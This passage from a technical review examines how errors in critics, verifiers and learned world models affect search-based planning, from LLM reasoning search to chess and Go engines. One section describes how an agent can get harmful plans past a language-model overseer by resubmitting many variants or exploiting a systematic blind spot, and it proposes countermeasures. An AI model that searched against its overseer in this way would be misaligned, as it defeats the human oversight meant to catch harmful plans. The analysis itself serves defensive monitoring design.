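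In practice, m and p are unlikely to stay constant. After a model makes a mistake, it predicts from states unlike those in its training data, so its errors can grow along the line. Longer plans are also harder to search with the same number of samples, which raises p. Either effect can make a moderate depth best.

### How far ahead planners can usefully look

In tests, planners that use learned models often do best at a moderate depth. *HaM-World* (2026) tested a learned model on four simulated control tasks, and the best depth on each was between 6 and 14 steps. Planning 20 steps ahead instead of the usual 6 lowered the score on three tasks, by 8.8% to 85.8%, and took 3.2 to 4.6 times as much computation. In *InJePA* (2026), a study of visual navigation, success fell from 64% with four-step plans to 58% with eight-step plans, and the error in predicted states rose by 19% between the fourth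 and eighth steps. This growing error is one possible cause of the drop in success. Another is that the planner considered 16 candidate plans at both depths, which cover less of the range of eight-step plans.

Language models that simulate websites show a similar pattern over even fewer steps. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) used GPT-4o to predict the pages that would follow each action. This helped at every depth tested, but the benefit began to shrink at two and three steps because the predicted sequences all looked somewhat correct and were hard to tell apart. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) also found that language models predict the next screen well but get much worse over whole procedures. Giving the model relevant tutorials improved results by up to 23% on one set of computer tasks, and the advantage was greatest in longer simulations.

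Short simulations can still help a lot. In *Beyond State Consistency* (2026), an agent on the simulated shop WebShop proposed several actions, a text model predicted the result of each, and the agent chose among them. Success rose from 14.5% to as much as 25.5% with Qwen3-8B as the agent, and from 19.0% to 26.5% with GPT-4o. But an agent that looks only a short way ahead can miss important later rewards. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) considers an agent that ignores every reward more than k steps away. In a task of T steps whose important rewards lie just out of range, the agent's worst-case loss grows in proportion to T/(k + 1). The usual remedy is to have a critic evaluate the leaves, where the search stops.

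A model's one-step accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will plan. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three models of a simple two-room navigation task, and the model with the lowest one-step error was the worst for planning toward distant goals. The models also differed in how much past information they used, so this does not prove that accuracy itself made planning worse.

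### When a larger search budget lowers accuracy

A language model solves a maths problem line by line, so a search can treat each line as a move. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) ran an AlphaZero-style search this way on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and Game24, where the goal is to make 24 from four numbers. They trained Llama2-7B on each task and built the critic on the same network. Then they kept both models fixed, replaced the rule that distributes the simulations, and called the new version ReSCALE.

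| Search rule | Budget | GSM8K | Game24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style | Small | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| AlphaZero-style | Medium | 56.7% | 84.3% |
| AlphaZero-style | Large | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| ReSCALE | Small | 55.1% | 71.6% |
| ReSCALE | Medium | 57.9% | 83.4% |
| ReSCALE | Large | 58.4% | 85.3% |

Accuracy fell at the largest budget under the old rule and kept rising under the new one. Because the critic was the same in both cases, its errors alone can't explain the decline. Ugadiarov and colleagues found that in failed searches, the old rule had made most of its visits to a few lines and neglected possibly better ones. The old rule also favours the most visited line when making its final choice, so an early preference could decide the result.

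ReSCALE divides its simulations among candidate lines by sequential halving. With eight lines and 24 simulations, it gives each line one simulation and drops the worse half. It then gives the remaining four lines two simulations each, and the last two lines four each. It also adds random noise to the initial ranking so that the search samples varied lines. In a separate test on GSM8K, the full method reached 60.1%. Removing sequential halving lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

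The new rule still relies heavily on the critic's value estimates. It multiplies each line's estimated value by at least 50, then adds the logarithm of the probability that the language model gives the line. A line with an estimated value 0.1 higher than another's can therefore score higher even if its probability is about 150 times lower.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the larger budgets also allowed wider trees and more simulations. The fall on Game24 is only 1.4 points, not much more than the variation between settings. The decline on GSM8K is clearer, but Llama2-7B dates from 2023, and a newer model might behave differently.

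In other searches, the critic does seem to cause the decline. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with generating several complete solutions. The beam search used a critic, which papers on reasoning often call a verifier, to decide which partial solutions to keep. Yu and colleagues measured how often each method produced at least one complete, correct solution.

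On the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, beam search was 7 percentage points ahead when each method finished one solution and 24 points behind when each finished 32. The deficit grew to 33 points when the verifier had not been trained on problems of that difficulty. Between 77% and 89% of the failed searches had produced a partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, but the verifier ranked it too low to keep.

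A verifier that discards partial solutions prunes the search, so searching further cannot correct its mistakes. The measure also favours variety because it requires only one correct solution among 32. Beam search produces many solutions with the same beginning, which may partly explain why it does worse than repeated sampling. Repeated sampling would also lose some of its lead if an imperfect judge had to pick the final answer.

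### How good a verifier has to be

An early experiment suggested that a verifier must reach a certain accuracy before tree search beats a simpler method. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) simulated verifiers of different quality by scoring solutions with the known answer and inverting the score with a fixed probability. Tree search did worse than choosing the best of several complete solutions when the verifier was up to 80% accurate, and better when it was about 90% accurate. GPT-4-Turbo could tell a right database query from a wrong one 76.5% of the time on one test set, which is below that level, but it reached 93.8% on school maths. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

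That search gave each step the highest score among several simulated completions, which helps explain the high threshold. If five completions are all wrong, an 80% accurate verifier has a 67% chance of giving at least one of them a high score, and a 90% accurate verifier still has a 41% chance. The threshold would be different if the search averaged the scores or if the verifier's mistakes were not independent.

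More recent results don't support a single threshold. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a search that keeps at most a fixed number of partial solutions at each depth. Once a depth is full, the search can only extend partial solutions at that depth or deeper. This stops the search from spending its whole budget on opening steps, but still lets it return to an earlier partial solution when a later one scores badly.

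Xu and colleagues ran this search and several others with Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of maths problems and one of programming problems. They evaluated the reasoning so far with either a specialised verifier or Llama itself, prompted to judge whether that reasoning was correct.

| Method | Specialised verifier | Llama as its own verifier |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no verifier | 39.6% | 39.6% |
| Best of 16 answers | 54.3% | 40.2% |
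| MCTS | 56.1% | 42.1% |
| Beam search | 56.9% | 42.5% |
| Width-limited search | 62.4% | 45.1% |

The width-limited search scored highest with both verifiers, so search can help even when the verifier is weak. But the choice of verifier mattered more than the search method. Switching to the weak verifier lowered every method's score by 14 to 17 points, and the best search with the weak verifier scored well below the simplest method with the strong one. When Llama was its own verifier, generating 16 answers was hardly better than generating one.

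### Plans that fit the model's mistakes

A planner can also improve its plan in the model without improving it in reality. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simulated maze where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal given as an image. A fixed model predicts the result of a sequence of actions. The original planner starts with random actions and adjusts them in small steps to bring the predicted result closer to the goal.

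Liu and colleagues carried out the plans from 720 saved simulator states and compared the actual distance from the goal with the predicted one.

| Adjustment steps | Actual error after carrying out the plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 23.0 |
| 30 | 22.8 |
| 90 | 23.4 |

Almost all the improvement in actual error came in the first ten steps. The predicted error kept falling through all 90 steps, and the gap between predicted and actual error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

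The same model was still useful for comparing plans that the planner had not adjusted to suit it. When Liu and colleagues gave it eight plans at a time, it picked the one that worked best 27% of the time for recorded action sequences and 22% of the time for plans from a generator trained on such recordings. For plans produced by 90-step searches, the rate was 12%, about the same as chance. Some decline is expected because the planner had already selected all eight plans for good predicted results, which leaves smaller differences to rank. However, the average gap between predicted and actual error was also larger for the searched plans, at 17.4 compared with less than 2 for the others.

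Liu and colleagues therefore let the generator propose plans and used the model only to choose among them. Across three models, this raised success in the maze from 67.6% to 78.7% with about 1% of the computation. Adding five adjustment steps, with a penalty for moving far from the original proposal, raised success to 89.1%. In a test on one model, two adjustment steps worked best and 20 were slightly worse.

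Language-model search usually chooses among written proposals instead of adjusting numbers continuously, so it has less freedom to exploit small errors. It behaves more like the maze planner when the model repeatedly rewrites a plan to raise a judge's score.

### Exact checkers and open-ended judgement

A critic's errors cannot make a search accept a wrong solution if an exact verifier must approve every solution. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) pairs a noisy reward model that uses few resources with a resource-intensive verifier, whose answer defines what is correct. The reward model only decides which candidates to check first. If one in five of its top-ranked candidates passes, the program needs about five checks to find a correct solution. A worse reward model makes the search slower or makes it run out of budget.

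*A World Model for Assembly Sequence Planning* (2026) shows this division of labour in a planner that chooses the order in which to place bricks. A learned model predicts which later placements will be possible, and exact calculations check collisions and stability. Success improved with search depth, and looking ahead halved the number of exact checks per brick. The learned model can be wrong about a distant step without ruining the structure, because each placement must still pass the exact checks before the planner accepts it.

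A checker is exact only about the property it checks. A formal proof checker confirms that a proof follows from its axioms, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and don't show whether it works on others. Checks written by a language model can accept wrong answers or reject right ones. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) has a model write small programs that check answers, then asks it to look for both kinds of error in them. These programs give the same result every time, so a search that finds a way to get a wrong answer accepted can use it repeatedly.

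Open-ended tasks, such as writing a persuasive report or a sensible business plan, have no equivalent check. Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search typically improves only marginally on other strong methods for these tasks, whereas in maths and programming it gains 10–40% over a model's single most likely answer. They also recommend backing up the maximum value when code either passes its tests or fails. This is sensible when a pass can be trusted, but with a noisy judge, taking the maximum favours plans the judge has overrated.

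One way to make a language model's judgement more useful is to ask it a narrower question. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for questions that require facts from several sources. Because language models tend to overrate their own work, the critic scores how much the latest step added instead of how good the whole state is, and the system adds this score to the previous state's value. With a small budget, the system outperformed parallel sampling with four times the resources, although that result reflects the whole system and not only the critic.

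Scoring progress doesn't remove a constant bias in the critic. If the critic overrates every step by 0.05, a branch is overrated by 0.5 after ten steps, unless the value has reached its upper limit. Longer branches then look better than they are. Because the system writes its answer once the value passes a threshold, it may also stop too soon.

### Using a language model to oversee plans

A language-model overseer that approves or rejects an agent's plans judges finished results, so deeper search by the agent does not reduce the overseer's errors. The risk from these errors depends heavily on how often the agent can try again. Suppose the overseer wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans. If the agent can submit 100 different harmful plans and the overseer's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is approved is 63%. If the errors are systematic, the agent needs to find only one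 kind of plan that the overseer misjudges, as KataGo's adversary did with rings of stones.

An overseer's score is more trustworthy when the planner has not searched for plans that raise it. The planner can use a different critic to choose its plan and submit only that plan to the overseer. Rejections should carry a penalty or be limited in number, because an agent that keeps revising until it gets approval is searching against the overseer, even if nobody designed it to. If the critic and the overseer share training data or a base model, they may make the same mistakes, and a separate critic then gives less protection.

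As with the robot agents and the maze planner, accuracy on ordinary plans is not enough to show that an overseer is reliable. A fair test would use plans from the planner it will oversee, at the same search budget, and identify the bad plans by human review or exact checks.

A program can check some conditions exactly, without a language model's judgement, such as whether a plan exceeds a spending limit or changes a forbidden file, provided the plan states its actions precisely. The overseer can also approve a few steps at a time and look at the real result before approving more. This stops prediction errors from building up over a long simulation, but it doesn't help when one of those steps does irreversible damage.

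## Testing and reducing the effect of a critic's error

A critic's error is only one possible reason for a bad move. The search may also have averaged in the values of poor replies, pruned the right move or barely searched it. In the proof for their subgoal planner, Wang and colleagues split the error in an action's value into errors from predicting what actions do, from the leaf scores and from running too few simulations. A chess program has the exact rules, so only the last two apply to it, along with any loss from pruning. A useful test changes one source of error and keeps the rest fixed.

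### Exact values at the leaves

The most direct test is to replace the critic's leaf scores with exact values and check whether the program then plays better moves. This works in small solved games and in chess endgames with up to seven pieces, where endgame tables list the result of every position under perfect play. Switching from one winning move to another doesn't change the result, so the test should count only moves that give up a win or a draw.

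One version of the test keeps the original tree and replaces the critic's leaf scores with exact ones. Another reruns the whole search with exact scores, which also shows how the critic affects which lines MCTS explores. The critic can't be the cause of any mistakes that remain in the second version, because even a one-ply search would play perfectly with exact leaf scores. In the drafting study, where exact values existed only in simulated worlds, using exact scores produced the gain of 1.6 points.

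A search can still miss the best move when its critic is right. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes such a position for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. The policy network gives a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4%, although the critic correctly rates the winning move higher, with a 90.3% chance of winning. Better leaf scores would do little to correct the policy network's error.

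### Chess networks against endgame tables

Published comparisons with endgame tables check the program's moves, not its leaf scores. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested Leela on nine three- and four-piece endings, using every position where a wrong move could change the result. The table shows how many mistakes a strong network made in three of these endings. The counts for 800 and 1,600 simulations are calculated from the published error rates.

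| Ending | Positions | Policy alone | 400 simulations | 800 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |

Search removed nearly all the mistakes, but the policy network made them, so the table doesn't show how many the critic would make without search. To test AlphaZero's critic alone, Ruoss and colleagues had it score the position after each legal move and played the move with the highest score. Nobody seems to have published that test for Leela on endgame tables.

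Individual positions do show the critic's influence. In one, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The policy slightly preferred the pawn move, but the critic scored the position after it at 0.105 and the position after the king move at 0.146. The search chose the king move with up to 1,600 simulations. It switched to the pawn move for good at about 2,700, when the tree was deep enough to confirm the win. In another position, the critic gave a drawing move 0.914 and a winning move 0.850, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to choose the winning move.

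In queen-against-rook endgames, the mistakes that remained after 400 simulations were all in positions where the deciding checkmate was many plies away. This is consistent with search correcting the critic mainly by reaching the end of the game. Endgames with so few pieces have few legal moves, so 400 simulations would correct the critic less in a crowded middlegame.

### Swapping or biasing the critic

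Without exact values, a researcher can run the same search with two different critics and count how often it selects different moves. When the selected move is the same, the search may have corrected both critics' errors, or both critics may have made the same mistake.

Most published experiments that swap networks replace the whole network, which changes the policy along with the critic. With 400 simulations, Haque and colleagues' weak network made 41,763 mistakes in pawn-against-pawn endings, and their strong one made 423. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) ran Leela's search with two versions of its network, one of which took its output from the second-to-last layer. With 2,048 nodes, the two versions solved 99.3% and 99.1% of one set of puzzles. Puzzles have forced solutions that a search can reach, whereas the endings often require plans too long for 400 simulations to find.

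*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compares two programs that differ in both their search methods and their networks. The gap between their mistake counts narrowed when both searched 400 nodes. But the researchers also capped Stockfish's rating at 2850, below its full strength, so some of its mistakes may come from the cap.

Biasing a critic on purpose gives more control. In the toy tree, White's move changes only when the added bias lowers every leaf score by more than 3 points.

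Adding a constant bias to the critic's scores is a weak test because the bias cancels whenever the search compares only unfinished leaves. A better test biases the scores of leaves with a feature the critic may misjudge, for example by raising the score of every leaf where a player has given up a pawn for an attack. MCTS programs with random elements can choose different moves in identical runs. If 9% of moves change between runs without the bias and 12% change when it is added, that is weak evidence that the bias matters.

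The reverse swap keeps the evaluator and changes the search. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did this with three learned models for pushing and navigation tasks. The models read actions in blocks of five, but the original planner sampled each action independently. A new planner that made one decision per block reduced failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 attempts. At least 74 of the original failures (55%) were therefore avoidable without improving the model or scoring rule.

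### Varying depth and simulations separately

Increasing the depth changes which positions the critic scores, while adding simulations at a fixed depth reduces sampling error. Ordinary MCTS mixes the two effects because its tree grows as simulations are added. Running full minimax with the same critic at several depths isolates the effect of depth. This test should compare even depths with even and odd with odd, because a critic that overrates the side to move shifts scores in opposite directions at even and odd depths.

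More simulations do not guarantee a deeper search of the moves that matter. In a puzzle described in *Chess AI* (2021), a shortage of simulations was not the main reason Leela missed a forced checkmate. Leela examined 60 million positions, of which 92.5% followed a different move and 7.4%, about 4.4 million, followed the move that forces mate.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) measured how the simulation budget affected the play of a small, fixed AlphaZero-style network. Against the same opponent, the network's average score rose from 0.318 with 200 visits per move to 0.748 with 1,600. With 600 visits, it chose the same move as its 10,000-visit search in only 72.4% of positions. Some of the disagreements must be between equally good moves, and agreeing with the longer search doesn't prove that a move is right.

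Braun also found that searching 16 lines in parallel lowered the rating by about 235 points with 100 visits but only about 45 with 1,000. A comparison of budgets should therefore keep the number of parallel lines fixed, or it will mix the effect of parallel search with the effect of the budget.

A larger search budget can also make the chosen move worse. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested KataGo on Go endgame puzzles that an exact solver can solve. Most start from positions where White wins by only half a point, so one slightly inferior move loses the game. As the budget grew from 100 to 102,400 visits, the strong network's accuracy first rose and then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one, because it gave both kinds of move a high chance of winning. The two hardest sets have only 22 puzzles each, so a few changed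 answers could account for much of the decline.

### Consistency checks and independent judges

We can detect some errors without knowing the correct value. If a position has only one legal move, its value must be the same before and after that move. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this rule and several others to Leela, using 400 search nodes per position and a scale from −1 to 1. Leela's scores changed by more than 0.05 after 6.3% of forced moves and by more than 0.25 after 0.05% of them.

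Searching eight times as many nodes reduced the number of inconsistencies by a factor of 3 to 6.6, or by roughly a third to a half for each doubling. An algorithm that repeatedly modified positions to increase the inconsistency found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. A critic can still pass every check and be wrong, for example if it overrates both versions of a position equally. The checks also measure errors in values, which may not change which move is chosen.

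For tasks without such rules, the finished plans need an independent judge whose score the search didn't optimize. If the plans improve greatly on the critic's score but not on the judge's, the search has probably exploited the critic's errors. The judge can also make errors. In the drafting study, Segan and colleagues trained judges on separate matches, but these judges still overrated the rarest 1% of human teams by 4 points.

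### Why average error ranks planners badly

Researchers often compare critics and other learned models by their average error. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested how well average error predicts success in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six matter for the task, such as the agent's position, and six do not, such as the position of a distracting object. The planner uses a model to predict four steps ahead and then looks up the exact value of the predicted state, so all the errors come from the model's predictions rather than the critic.

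The experiment used 48 models made by adding controlled amounts of noise to the true rules, and seven more trained from data. The rank correlation between total error and planning success was −0.25, where −1 would mean that a model with lower error always planned more successfully. The correlation was −0.84 when only the error in the six relevant numbers was counted. Two of the noisy models had almost the same total error, but one reached the goal 97% of the time and the other 37%.

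Relevant error is also an incomplete measure. Neither measure reliably ranked the seven trained models, and the model with the lowest relevant error succeeded only 4% of the time. Another model was trained on random actions, which rarely included the agent picking up the key. Its average errors looked small, but it failed to predict that the agent would be carrying the key after a pickup. The planner therefore treated the goal as unreachable and never reached it.

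A critic that scores every unfinished leaf 200 centipawns too high has a large average error but may never change the move the search chooses. Another critic may lose games because it misjudges only the positions with one particular refutation. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) similarly reports that, for learned models, the correction that left more squared error sometimes led to better actions. The decision loss a critic causes with a given search is a better measure than its average error, and the test positions should include the rare ones where a single move decides the result.

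### Training the critic on search results

If a search's values are more accurate than its critic's, the critic can learn from them. Let e be the critic's worst-case error. With enough simulations, a search of depth H returns values that are wrong by at most γᴴe. The critic then learns these values with an additional error f, which covers sampling and imperfect fitting. After one round, the limit on the critic's error is

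e′ = γᴴ·e + f.

Repeating this moves the limit towards f/(1 − γᴴ). With γ = 0.95, H = 10 and f = 0.02, an initial error of 0.5 falls to about 0.08 after five rounds and eventually to 0.05. The final value is 0.03 when searching 20 steps ahead and 0.4 when searching one step ahead, and no search depth brings it below f.

Without discounting, the formula gives no finite limit, but there is one if the game has a fixed length, as in Efroni and colleagues' analysis. If the game lasts 40 steps and the program searches ten steps ahead, training can reduce the error at the start of the game to 4f, or 0.08 in the example.

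Shah and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that a loop of this kind works with discounting. In each round, the program picks positions uniformly at random, searches from each one with the current critic, and estimates the value of any other position by averaging the search results from nearby positions. The theorem assumes that nearby positions have similar values, which is often false in chess, where moving one pawn can turn a win into a draw. The method also needs many samples. If each position is described by d numbers, reaching a final error of ε takes a number of samples that grows roughly as ε^−(4+d). With d = 10, halving the error takes about 16,000 times as many samples.

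Averaging nearby results keeps the recursion stable because an average can't be further off than the least accurate value in it. Other ways of fitting a critic can magnify errors. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two positions in which the critic always values the second at twice the first. In a simplified version, both true values are 0, play moves from the first position to the second and stays there, and the critic trains only on the first.

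If the critic values the first position at e, a search of n steps returns 2γⁿe, which becomes the position's new value. With γ = 0.95, the error grows every round unless n is at least 14. Winnicki and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded if the search is long enough, counting any further steps that a fixed policy plays before the critic scores the position.

### Learning from leaves and from finished games

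The search applies the critic to leaves, which can look quite different from positions that occur in games. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver therefore trained a critic at the leaves in *TDLeaf(λ)*. In minimax, the root's value is the critic's score for the leaf reached when both sides play their best moves. After each game, the method adjusts the critic so that its scores for these leaves move closer to the scores from later searches and to the final result.

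The chess program KnightCap began with reasonable piece values and every other part of its evaluation set to zero. Training on the leaves of its searches raised its online rating from 1650 to about 2100 in 308 games against people and other programs. Training on the positions from the games instead raised it by about 200 points in 300 games. In backgammon, neither method improved a critic that had already trained on 270,000 games. The searches there were only two plies deep, so the leaves were probably much like the positions in the games.

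The choice of training opponents also mattered. A version of KnightCap that trained for 600 games against itself lost 89–11 to the version trained online. KnightCap's play had no random element, so its games against itself were often similar to each other and unlike its games against other opponents.

AlphaZero-style programs avoid such repetition by adding randomness to their self-play. Their critics learn mainly from game results instead of the search's values. These results contain no critic error, but they reflect both players' later mistakes, so a lost position can count as a win if the opponent missed the refutation.

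### Positions that training never visits

Training corrects a critic more readily when it overrates a move than when it underrates one. The program plays overrated moves and learns from the bad results, but it avoids underrated moves and so gets no results that would correct the error. Random exploration helps, but many positions still never occur in training.

*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) shows the result in noughts and crosses, where every legal position could be checked. AlphaZero learned to play perfectly, but its critic still rated some won positions as losses. The critic's errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited. The errors did no harm in ordinary play, because the search avoided or corrected them. They could matter against an opponent who steers towards such positions,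 as KataGo's adversary did.

One way to reduce a critic's error is to add unfamiliar positions to its training data. Grupen and colleagues rotated and mirrored each position and added the version whose score differed most from the original's. They also sometimes let the critic choose the move directly, which exposed its mistakes during training. Together, the two changes reduced the critic's average error by up to 55% in the games they tested.

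Braun starts about half of the self-play games from earlier positions that have promising untried moves. It favours positions where the search had substantially corrected the critic's value. This directs training towards known errors, but Braun doesn't report how much strength it adds. The method cannot help where the search and the critic give the same wrong value.

### Searching further where the score is unstable

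Selective deepening extends the search at unstable leaves until the critic's score is reliable. Its simplest form is Shannon's proposal to play out exchanges before scoring. Programs can also extend lines with checks, or leaves whose score changes sharply after one more ply.

Selective deepening takes far less computation than searching the whole tree more deeply. Suppose 5% of leaves are unstable and, from each of these, there are three forcing moves to follow at each ply. Following them for four plies adds about four new leaves for every original leaf in the tree. Searching all 35 legal moves at each ply to the same depth would replace every original leaf with 1.5 million.

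Recognising which positions need more search is difficult. Braun found that extra simulations helped most in contested positions, where one move was moderately ahead but others were still plausible. Simple rules that stopped the search once most visits went to one move tended to stop in these positions. Changes in the score are also no guide to an error that persists. KataGo's score for a lost ring of stones often changes only just before the capture, so a rule that waits for a change would extend the search too late.

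### Mixing a critic with playouts or rules

Averaging a critic's score with a second estimate helps if the two make different mistakes. If both have random errors with a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

σ·√((1 + ρ)/2).

Averaging two estimates that each have random error σ gives an error of 0.71σ if their errors are independent, 0.95σ if the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, and σ if they are identical. A less accurate second estimate needs less weight. If playouts have twice the critic's random error and the two errors are independent, weighting them equally gives an error 12% larger than the critic's alone, while giving the playouts a weight of 20% gives an error 11% smaller.

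Biases cancel only if they point in opposite directions. If a critic is 0.3 too optimistic and playouts are 0.1 too pessimistic, their average is 0.1 too optimistic. But random playouts and a piece count both tend to miss a quiet refutation, so combining them would not reveal it. Świechowski and colleagues describe a common mixture, MCTS-RAVE, which combines a move's own average with its results from anywhere in the simulations. The second estimate has more data but is biased, because the same move can be good in one position and bad in another.

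The program can use exact rules instead of the critic at some leaves, for example by looking up the result in an endgame table. This removes the critic's error at those leaves. But if the critic is too optimistic about unfinished positions, the program may then choose a slightly lost position over a correctly scored draw.
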